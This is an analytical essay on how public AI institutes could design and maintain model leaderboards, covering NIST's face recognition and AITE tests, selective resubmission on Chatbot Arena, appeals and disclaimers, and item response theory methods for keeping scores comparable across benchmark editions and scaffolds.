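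NIST's face recognition tests are good evidence that a government ranking can be useful. Companies and public agencies often expect a supplier to have taken them, and some contracts require it, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. The public has benefited too. In December 2019 NIST published a comparison of error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million photographs. A report on one company's product couldn't have shown whether differences in error rates between groups extended across the industry.

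A ranking suits tests that an institute can easily repeat on many models and that show gaps between models larger than the measurement error. It works poorly for tests that need weeks of elicitation per model. A ranking also needs permanent upkeep. For example, NIST paused its face tests for just over a month in 2025 to update its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*.

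For an institute that depends on voluntary access, the larger risk may be losing developers' cooperation. A developer that expects to come last has a reason to stop sharing unreleased models. The institute could reduce this risk by ranking only released models and keeping its pre-release findings out of the leaderboard.

### Results too dangerous to rank

A ranking of models by how well they help people make nerve agents would show a criminal which one to use. The Canadian institute advises withholding dangerous data and methods of defeating safeguards, but here even a bare list of names and scores could do harm. The danger is greatest with models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them later.

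CAISI's agreement with Scale AI has now produced a test of this kind, so it evidently outlasted the institute's name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

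Those averages show that safeguards in chemistry are weak without showing anyone which model to choose. For tests like this one, an institute could publish the average and the range, and give named results to governments and the developers concerned. It would name a model publicly only after the developer has fixed the weakness, which may never be possible if the model is downloadable.

Withholding results also spares developers embarrassment, and an institute could misuse this to protect a company its government favours. The institute should therefore decide, before it sees any scores, which kinds of result it will withhold.

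### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

None of the national institutes runs a standing leaderboard, but NIST began one outside CAISI in July 2026. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the leaderboard, called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its road map, NIST (2026) says it wants to be a "neutral 3rd party" that tests models on unreleased data.

AITE has two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an original dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. It will accept a very limited number of extra tests and models in the first phase, a small number in the second and a large number in the third, and AITE will keep growing in the fourth. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for the later phases, which it says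 depend on capacity and interest.

The three tests so far all involve analysing images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* has scores for one system, an open model from autumn 2025 identified only as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better. The last column, calculated from the scoring rules, shows what a model could score by giving the same answer every time.

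| Test | Task | Trials | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons) | Give the probability that an image shows two dots, one dot or none | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or lower, if NIST averages the error over the three probabilities |
| Human genome | Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.50 |
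| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03–0.10) | 1.00 |

NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) defines the score as the average of how often a model accepts a wrong list and how often it rejects a correct one, so lower is better. A model that accepted every list would have error rates of 100% and 0%, for a score of 0.50. Example Model 1 did worse, scoring 0.56, and with 10,000 trials chance is a very unlikely explanation. Reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44. NIST doesn't explain the result, but the model may misread these images in some consistent way, or there may be a fault in the prompt or the scoring.

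Testing was due to open to others in August 2026, but NIST does not appear to have posted results for any other model, so AITE has rules for a ranking but no ranking yet. The tests also have little to do with the risks the institutes study. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on other data or tasks.

### Who may enter

AITE is open to anyone who accepts its rules, and NIST tests models in the order in which they arrive. NIST's face tests work the same way and are free and open to developers worldwide, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of them. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the main test had more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, and that the most accurate included those of CloudWalk, a Chinese company, and QazSmartVision, from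 Kazakhstan. NIST, a US agency, has thus kept publishing a ranking in which foreign companies do very well.

Open entry works for face recognition because companies need a NIST result to win contracts. AI developers don't yet face that pressure, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay out. An institute can partly solve this by testing downloadable models without waiting for developers to submit them. For closed models, it could list the developers that declined, so readers don't mistake the best entrant for the best model.

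The institute also needs to define which entries it will publish. In its overview of AITE, NIST promises to post results for all submitted systems, but in its road map it promises them for each "eligible" model and doesn't define the word. Until it does, NIST could call a model ineligible after seeing its score.

NIST's 2021 *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* does not require entries to be commercially available or in use. This lets universities take part, but buyers can't assume that a ranked algorithm is the one on sale. Leaderboards for buyers should list only products on sale or clearly label research entries.

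### Who runs the model

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how NIST tests face recognition software on its own computers. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's, then measures its speed, runs the full test and publishes a report. The software may not contact any outside server. If it tries, NIST will stop all tests for that organisation and delete its test reports.

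This arrangement keeps the photographs away from developers and prevents them from swapping in a better algorithm during the test. The same arrangement would be harder to use with a frontier model. The model may need far more computing power than the institute has, and the developer may refuse to hand over its most valuable asset. AITE protects submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material, but that may not persuade a leading company to submit one.

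The usual alternative is to send the questions to the model on the developer's servers. The developer could then keep a copy of them, or serve the institute a different version of the model from the one its customers use. An institute can ask the developer to promise not to store the questions, buy access through an ordinary customer account, and replace the questions regularly. These precautions lower the risk, but none protects as well as running the model on a computer with no outside connection.

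The weakest option is to let developers run the test and report their own scores, because they could keep trying until they got a result they liked.

### Who holds the test data

NIST collects the photographs for its face tests from government sources and gives developers no training images. AITE relies on outside data providers, which will let it cover many more subjects, but someone outside NIST will have seen the test data. The road map has no rule against a data provider entering a model in its own test. A genetics company could supply the images for a new test and then submit a model it had trained on very similar ones. NIST should bar such entries or mark them in the results.

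Data providers can also shape the ranking without cheating, because every dataset suits some models better than others. In the early phases NIST will choose providers by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects. It hasn't said that it will also look for a balance of subjects or interests.

In the DualChem project, Scale both published the benchmark and tested the models, despite its commercial ties to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the general problem, using the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides part of its testing and giving Scale and Chatbot Arena as examples. Hiding questions reduces contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding flawed ones. An institute could let an independent reviewer inspect the live questions, and could publish questions once it has retired them.

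### How often a developer may resubmit

A developer that can enter as often as it likes and publish only its best result can climb a leaderboard by luck. Suppose it tests ten variants of a model that are all equally good. Each score has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the true value. Each variant has about a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points above its true value. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%, so the best score has about an even chance of being at least 15 points too high.

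The expected error can be calculated in the same way. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, the best of *n* equally good variants is too high on average by

σ × *n* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all values of *z*. With σ at 10 points, the results are:

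| Variants tested | Expected error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so a limit of three entries would still leave more than half of the error that ten would produce. A better remedy is to measure the chosen variant again on fresh data, as the Network advises for tuned prompts. If the variants are equally good, the new score's expected error is zero.

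Chatbot Arena, a popular private leaderboard, relies on users' votes between unnamed AI models, as France's compar:IA does. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. On Arena's scale, a 15-point lead means users are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

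*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many variants privately, choose one to release and withdraw the others' scores. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes that scores come from an unbiased sample, and choosing the best result breaks that assumption.

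In a simulation from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. If the standard error were 10 points, luck alone could hardly produce such a gain, so the simulated variants must have differed in quality or had much less precise scores. The researchers also entered several variants on the real Arena and found that a developer could gain an advantage even with identical or nearly identical models.

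Singh and colleagues also criticized the uneven distribution of Arena's data. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. By their estimate, even limited extra data could improve a model's performance on Arena's questions by up to 112% in relative terms. Developers can use the data to tune a model to the questions Arena's users ask and the style of answer they like, which may not make it better at anything else.

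Arena's operators disputed much of this. The Decoder reported that they alleged "factual errors and misleading statements" and denied that entering several variants automatically gives an advantage, though they were considering some of the recommendations. They said they rank only the model a company releases. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they wrote that they show the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the service for users.

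The reply about released models would address the point about luck if Arena calculated the public score only from votes cast after the company had made its choice. It doesn't address the objection from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, that the policy encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how their other variants performed. The explanation about popular models is reasonable for a service that wants to please its users, but a public body would have to give more weight to equal treatment. Some of the study's authors had submitted models to Arena, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

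LMArena has since tightened its written rules. Under its September 2025 policy, it includes only generally available models on the leaderboard and records changes to its method in a public log.

NIST's face tests prevent most of this cherry-picking. A developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software, and NIST publishes every result under the developer's name. NIST was less strict in a 2016 test on images of child exploitation, when it allowed anonymous entries and gave developers interim results before the public report. Those rules were sensible for a test meant to help developers improve, but they would be poor rules for a ranking.

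Developers may enter the main face tests only once every four months. Grother and colleagues wrote that the rule was meant to limit how fast developers can tune their algorithms to the test data and to save computing power. It was still in force when NIST updated its page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) in April 2025. NIST also features a developer's two most recent algorithms rather than its two best, so a lucky old score eventually drops off the main page. A better old algorithm may drop off too, although NIST keeps the reports in an archive.

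AITE's road map sets no limit on resubmission. A four-month wait between submissions may be too long for AI models, since developers can release several in that time. An institute could instead test each public release once, repeat a test only to correct a technical fault, and show the number of attempts beside the score.

### What to display

NIST says the AITE leaderboard will show the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result. These are necessary, but a reader also needs to know what the score rewards. In AITE's public safety test, a model can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that an emergency is happening only 1% of the time. The published formula then reduces to:

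score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

The multiplier is 20 × 99, because there are 99 ordinary situations for each emergency. In a test with 3,000 trials, one false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score. A model that caught every emergency but raised two false alarms would score at least 1.32 and rank below a model that always answered "no emergency", which would score 1.00. If NIST applied the formula as published, Example Model 1's score of 0.07 means it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies.

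A dispatcher who watches hundreds of cameras may reasonably want to avoid false alarms, but the owner of a chemical plant might prefer a hundred false alarms to one missed fire. The formula's weights suit the dispatcher. NIST could publish the false-alarm and missed-fire rates beside the score and let buyers apply their own weights.

An overall rank can also hide differences between groups of users. NIST tests software that estimates people's ages from photographs, and Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* analysed the August 2026 results. An algorithm from Regula came first when every age was given equal weight, but ROC's did particularly well at ages 16 to 20, Yoti's led at 23 to 29, and Idemia's led at 80 to 87. A shop that sells alcohol should care much more about teenagers than about pensioners. It should also care whether the estimates are too high or too low, since the ROC and Yoti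 algorithms tended to overestimate teenagers' ages.

Leaderboards should let readers sort by the group or task that matters to them. They should also give models the same rank when the gap between their scores is small compared with its uncertainty. Otherwise, a developer may spend heavily to move from third to second when the difference is mostly chance.

### How to handle errors and appeals

Scoring mistakes can greatly change a ranking. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its Open LLM Leaderboard had rejected correct mathematical answers because of their format. After it rescored 3,751 entries, some models moved more than 200 places, according to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

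NIST handles many technical faults in its face tests before publication. If a developer's software crashes, NIST sends the developer whatever diagnostic information it has and asks for a corrected version. If NIST later finds an error, it may run the test again. But the 2021 agreement gives developers no formal way to appeal and makes them promise not to bring any claim over the test.

Outsiders have also challenged NIST in print. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame used *IET Biometrics* to criticise a NIST study of whether iris recognition becomes less accurate as people age. The journal also published NIST's rebuttal, and NIST's *IREX VI* thanks it for printing both. Publishing criticism and rebuttal is a good way to argue about methods, but much too slow for a company that has lost a contract because of a faulty score.

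An institute could give each developer two weeks before publication to report technical errors. People who hadn't run the test would decide the appeals. A developer could ask for a correction but couldn't withdraw its model, because that would make the results selective, as they were on Arena. If an appeal succeeded, the institute would publish a note of what had changed and apply the correction to every model. Otherwise the companies with the most staff to look for mistakes would gain the most.

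Hidden questions make appeals harder, because a developer can't dispute an answer it isn't allowed to see. The institute could show the disputed questions to an independent expert instead. For public benchmarks, outsiders can look for mistakes by repeating the test. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, dariocava and colleagues, 2026) describes the work UK AISI has been doing on this with the EvalEval Coalition.

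### How to disclaim endorsement

NIST lets developers use their face recognition results as they like, provided they include a link to the test's website and a statement that the results are not an endorsement. This disclaimer protects NIST from claims that it recommended a product, but does little to change how companies advertise. AITE has a similar disclaimer.

If a leaderboard has enough categories, almost every competent company can claim to rank near the top of one, and companies often publicize the category that flatters them most. In January 2026 Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* quoted Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, on the accuracy of the company's age estimates for white men aged 18 to 30 in photographs with a certain distance between the eyes. His figure came from NIST, but most buyers need to know how accurate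 the estimates are for a wider range of customers. Neurotechnology advertises a third place in one scenario involving masks in its *FRTE Face Masks Effects*.

An institute could require advertisements that cite its ranking to give the category, the date, the number of entrants and the overall result. It would need a way to enforce this, such as refusing the next entry from a company that breaks the rule. Even then, a government ranking will affect sales, and a buyer that makes a NIST score a condition of a contract treats it as a kind of approval despite the disclaimer.

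### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranks companies by their safety practices. Outside experts review evidence in areas such as risk assessment and governance, then give each company letter grades. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its policy aims are relevant when interpreting the grades, even though outside experts assign them.

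The grader should publish its governance criteria in advance so that companies know what to improve. Keeping the questions secret would serve no purpose, because they have no fixed set of correct answers. However, companies might improve only their paperwork. A company that publishes a long safety policy gives reviewers more to praise than one that takes the same precautions without describing them. Reviewers should therefore distinguish between evidence of bad practice and a lack of evidence.

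The choice of reviewers matters too. Suppose five reviewers grade companies E and F on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company E | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.20 |
| Company F | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.88 |

Every reviewer puts E ahead, so the order is fairly reliable. The grades are much less reliable because they depend on how strict the reviewers are. If Reviewer 4 graded only F, E's average would rise to 2.50 even though the company hadn't changed. Each reviewer should therefore grade every company. Reviewers should also work alone at first, declare any financial or professional ties, and give written reasons. The publisher should show the individual grades as well as the average.

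Companies should be able to correct factual errors before publication, for example by showing that they have an incident-response plan, but not to negotiate their grades. A government institute would have particular trouble defending grades, because a company could reasonably ask whether a low one reflected its safety practices or its relations with the government. The institute could avoid much of that argument by publishing only facts anyone can check, such as whether a company has a safety policy, lets outsiders test its models before release and reports serious incidents.

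## Keeping scores comparable over time

A leaderboard that runs for several years can't keep the same questions. Some leak into training data, some turn out to be faulty, and others become too easy. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each time the institute changes the questions, it has to work out whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test.

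### What goes wrong with a raw average

Suppose an institute replaces half of its 200 faulty programs with harder ones. A model that repaired 60% of the old set might repair only 45% of the new one. Its successor could repair 55% of the new set, which is an improvement, but look worse next to the earlier score of 60%.

Correcting faulty checks can raise scores. If 20 of the 200 automatic checks reject correct repairs, a model that repairs 162 of the other 180 programs scores 81%. Once staff fix the checks, the same model would probably score about 90%. If the institute uses the fixed checks only for new models, they get an advantage of about nine points over the old ones.

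Saturation makes benchmarks less useful for comparing models, even if the questions don't change. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on three mathematics benchmarks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 97.4%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%. A plain average of the four benchmarks would shrink that 38-point gap to about 10 points, because the two models score almost the same on the three saturated ones.

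### The one-parameter model

CAISI deals with this by using item response theory (IRT), which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. IRT estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI chose the simplest version, which has one parameter per question. If a model with ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ, its chance of success is

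*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty (δ) equals its ability (θ). A model with θ = 1 solves 73% of tasks at δ = 0 and 27% of tasks at δ = 2. If an institute starts with tasks at δ = 0 and replaces half of them with tasks at δ = 2, the model's average falls from 73% to 50%, even though its ability hasn't changed. Replacing all of them lowers the average to 27%.

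A better model with θ = 2 would score 88% on the old tasks but 50% on the new ones. Comparing that 50% with the older model's 73% would rank the better model lower, while comparing their θ values would rank them correctly.

CAISI estimates these values by putting the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each task, and finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit them. The July 2026 assessment used 35 models and 15 benchmarks. According to its benchmark list, six are older tests, such as MMLU Pro, that CAISI has dropped from its main results table but still uses in the calculation.

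The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of solving any given task by *e*, or about 2.7. CAISI converts θ to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds:

points = (400 / ln 10) × θ + constant ≈ 174 × θ + constant

The models with θ = 1 and θ = 2 are therefore 174 points apart, wherever the institute sets zero. In May 2026 CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, each with a margin of just under 30 points either way. The 261-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 4.5 times as high. On a task that Opus 4.6 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 82% of the time.

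Equal gaps in points can look very different as percentages. A gain of 400 points raises a model's chance of solving a medium task from 50% to 91%, but raises its chance on an easy one only from 90% to 99%. Chatbot Arena uses the same conversion, but its odds are of winning a user's vote, while CAISI's are of solving a task.

The one-parameter model is also known as the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains that, under this model, a test-taker's number of correct answers contains all the information in the data about that test-taker's ability. If all AI systems take the same tasks and the tasks have equal weight, the Rasch model therefore ranks the systems exactly as a raw average would. It improves on the average only when systems have taken different tasks, which happens when an institute changes its questions.

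### One ability, or several

The formula assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on every task. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in mathematics, and every task has a difficulty of 1. The model scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of coding and mathematics tasks, so its estimated ability is 1. If the next edition is three-quarters coding, the model scores 62% and its rating rises by about 80 points on CAISI's scale, even though the model has not improved.

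Real models specialise in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a single ability to predict models' scores on many benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

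A longer test wouldn't solve this problem, because extra questions average out random error but don't remove an error that always favours the same model. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *AI Cartography* and found that non-random error remained whatever structure of abilities they assumed.

CAISI limits the damage in two ways. It fits a separate scale for cyber tasks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched a model released two months later than the one it matched overall. In May, CAISI also gave equal weight to each of five domains, so adding coding tasks wouldn't have increased the weight of coding. Equal weighting gives this protection only if the domains stay the same. The May index included ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in CAISI's results, but the July report doesn't list it. If CAISI still weighted the domains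 equally, each remaining domain's share rose from 20% to 25%. Neither report gives the index a version number or explains the change.

### Tasks that discriminate unequally

The one-parameter model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI's index lets this vary, and its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ability rises by ten points on Epoch's scale, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

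An institute that wrongly assumed the benchmarks had equal discrimination would read those results as different amounts of progress. On a scale like CAISI's, the same improvement would come out as about 140 points if the institute used only WeirdML and about 365 if it used only ARC-AGI. Replacing one benchmark with the other could therefore make progress seem to speed up or slow down.

Guessing and faulty questions cause similar errors. The formula gives a very weak model almost no chance on a hard task, but the model can guess right a quarter of the time if the task is a multiple-choice question with four options. If the answer key is wrong, even the best model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. CAISI accepts these limits to keep the method simple, and says that the one-parameter model predicts results well. CAISI has promised a longer account of the method, which should include a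 test of how much the ratings change when discrimination varies.

### Linking an old edition to a new one

If two editions have no tasks or models in common, their results can't be placed on a common scale. Suppose the best model of 2026 scores 73% on that year's tasks, and the best model of 2027 scores 73% on a completely new set. The second model may be no better, or it may be far better and have faced much harder tasks. The results can't show which is true, because adding the same number to every model's ability and every task's difficulty in the 2027 edition leaves all the predicted scores unchanged.

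An institute can solve this by keeping some of the old tasks. Suppose it keeps 50 of its 200 programs, and those 50 had an average difficulty of 0 on the 2026 scale. When it analyses the 2027 results separately, the same 50 have an average difficulty of −1.2. The tasks haven't changed, so the 2027 scale must be 1.2 units too low, and the institute adds 1.2 to every 2027 value. A new model that scored 0.8 is therefore at 2.0 on the 2026 scale, 174 points above an older model at 1.0.

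The shift of 1.2 is an estimate. If the differences for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the shift is about 15 points on CAISI's scale with 50 shared tasks and 47 points with five. This error moves every new model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the new models rank against one another, but it does affect any claim that this year's models are better than last year's.

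Shared tasks stop working as a link if they leak. Suppose a new model has a true ability of 1 but has memorised some of the old tasks, so it scores 88% on them instead of 73%. The formula then overestimates its ability as 2. The model scores 27% on the new tasks, which it has not memorised, so the formula puts their difficulty at 3 when it is really 2. A second model that takes only the new tasks will then be overrated by 1 point, even though it never saw the leaked ones. Contamination in one developer's model can therefore inflate the scores of all the others and look like progress across the industry.

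The institute can check each shared task separately for leaks or changes. If most tasks have shifted by about 1.2 and one has shifted by 3, the outlier has probably leaked or changed, and the institute should drop it from the tasks used to link old and new scores. Hidden questions, such as those in AITE, lower the risk of leaks.

If all the old tasks have leaked, the institute can use old models to link the new scores to the old ones. It runs several old models on the new tasks and uses their known abilities to estimate how hard the tasks are. The results have to include both successes and failures, because the institute can learn almost nothing about a task's difficulty if every old model fails it.

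Scores can also be hard to compare when too few results link two sets of benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's, even though both use the same formula, because few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones.

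### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known public index of this kind. It never needs two benchmarks to share a question. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. The formula is

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope that measures how sharply the benchmark discriminates.

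| | CAISI's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Results used | Individual tasks | Average score on each benchmark |
| Source of results | CAISI's own tests | Epoch's tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports |
| Discrimination | Assumed equal | Estimated for each benchmark |
| Scale | 400 points mean ten times the odds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
| Published interval | 95% | 90% |

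By using averages, Epoch can include benchmarks whose developers never published results for each question. But this makes the index depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count roughly twice, even though no answers had changed. An institute that runs its own tests has the results for each task and can avoid this problem.

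Developers may publish only their best scores. Epoch reduces this risk by running its own tests and using independent results. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark can distinguish between models.

A model's ECI can change after its release even if its own results don't. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch fits all the data together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI later listed the two models at 162.5 and 161.7, with overlapping 90% intervals. Both scores had risen by more than the gap between them, and it was never clear from the data which model was ahead.

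These revisions are a normal result of better data, but they make it easy to compare scores that aren't comparable. Someone who compared a June score of 161 with a September score of 162.5 might report progress when the score had only been recalculated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, avoided this by using a frozen copy of the April 2026 data.

The choice of scale also affects what an institute can claim. Epoch says that a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability* objects that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. Claims about which of two models is better are therefore safer than claims that progress has doubled in speed. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting such accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the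 time on average.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions of this kind

An institute has to know how precise a score is before it can tell whether the score has changed. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), starts from a distinction that most reports leave out. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

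The best estimate of both is often the same number, but the margins of error differ. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of repairing each program in one half of the 200 and a 30% chance for each program in the other half, so its accuracy is 60%. The table gives the 95% margin of error, calculated from these invented figures.

| Attempts at each program | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
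| 1 | ±5.4 points | ±6.8 points |
| 10 | ±1.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.2 points |

More attempts measure the model's performance on these 200 programs more precisely, but only testing more programs can show whether another 200 would have been easier. A buyer who wants to know which of two models did better on a fixed test can use the first column of results. An institute that plans to replace its questions next year needs the second column, because it is treating this year's questions as a sample.

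Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for this work. In its simplest form, such a model resembles CAISI's formula:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ + *b*

Here *b* is the easiness of a question, the opposite of δ. The mixed model differs in treating the values of *b* as random draws from a larger population of questions and estimating how widely that population varies. Its results can therefore extend to questions nobody has asked yet.

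NIST's *New Report* tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). Statistical mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of frontier models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking that was firm for one set of questions might not hold for another. The usual margin-of-error formula, which treats each question as a random draw, gave margins that were too wide for benchmark accuracy.

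The analysis also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were a poor guide to a question's difficulty for the models. An institute that replaces one "hard" question with another therefore can't assume the test is still equally difficult. It has to try the new question on some models first.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show that tests with the same average score can need different maintenance. Models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin questions, models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, but did much better on some questions than others. On the fallacies, their answers to a given question varied more between runs, but their scores varied less from question to question. Replacing a few penguin questions could therefore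 change the score noticeably, while repeated runs would help more on the fallacies.

Mixed models need more assumptions than averages do. The most doubtful assumption is that the questions resemble a random sample, since question writers often choose ones that current AI models fail. If a different team writes the next edition, its questions may come from a different population, and no formula can correct for that unless the two editions share tasks or AI models. The narrower intervals are useful only if the institute has checked these assumptions.

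### Scaffolds need version numbers too

Item response theory (IRT) can adjust for harder tasks, but it treats the ability it estimates as a property of the model alone. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the estimate also reflects the scaffold, the software built around the model. To address this, CAISI controls the scaffold and token budget in all its tests. This keeps its own results consistent but may not show each model's full ability.

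ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect can be. The benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has a model play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same hidden games.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness ("harness" means scaffold), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort.

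| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in its best run in the Standard harness, so the choice of harness affected its score more than the amount of reasoning did.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the service with these settings, so it has an interest in the result, but a test that discards a model's reasoning also differs from how customers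 use the model.

Either harness is acceptable, as either kind of prompt was for models C and D, but scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra's score in the Standard harness is 62.7%, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now labels the harness for each result on its leaderboard.

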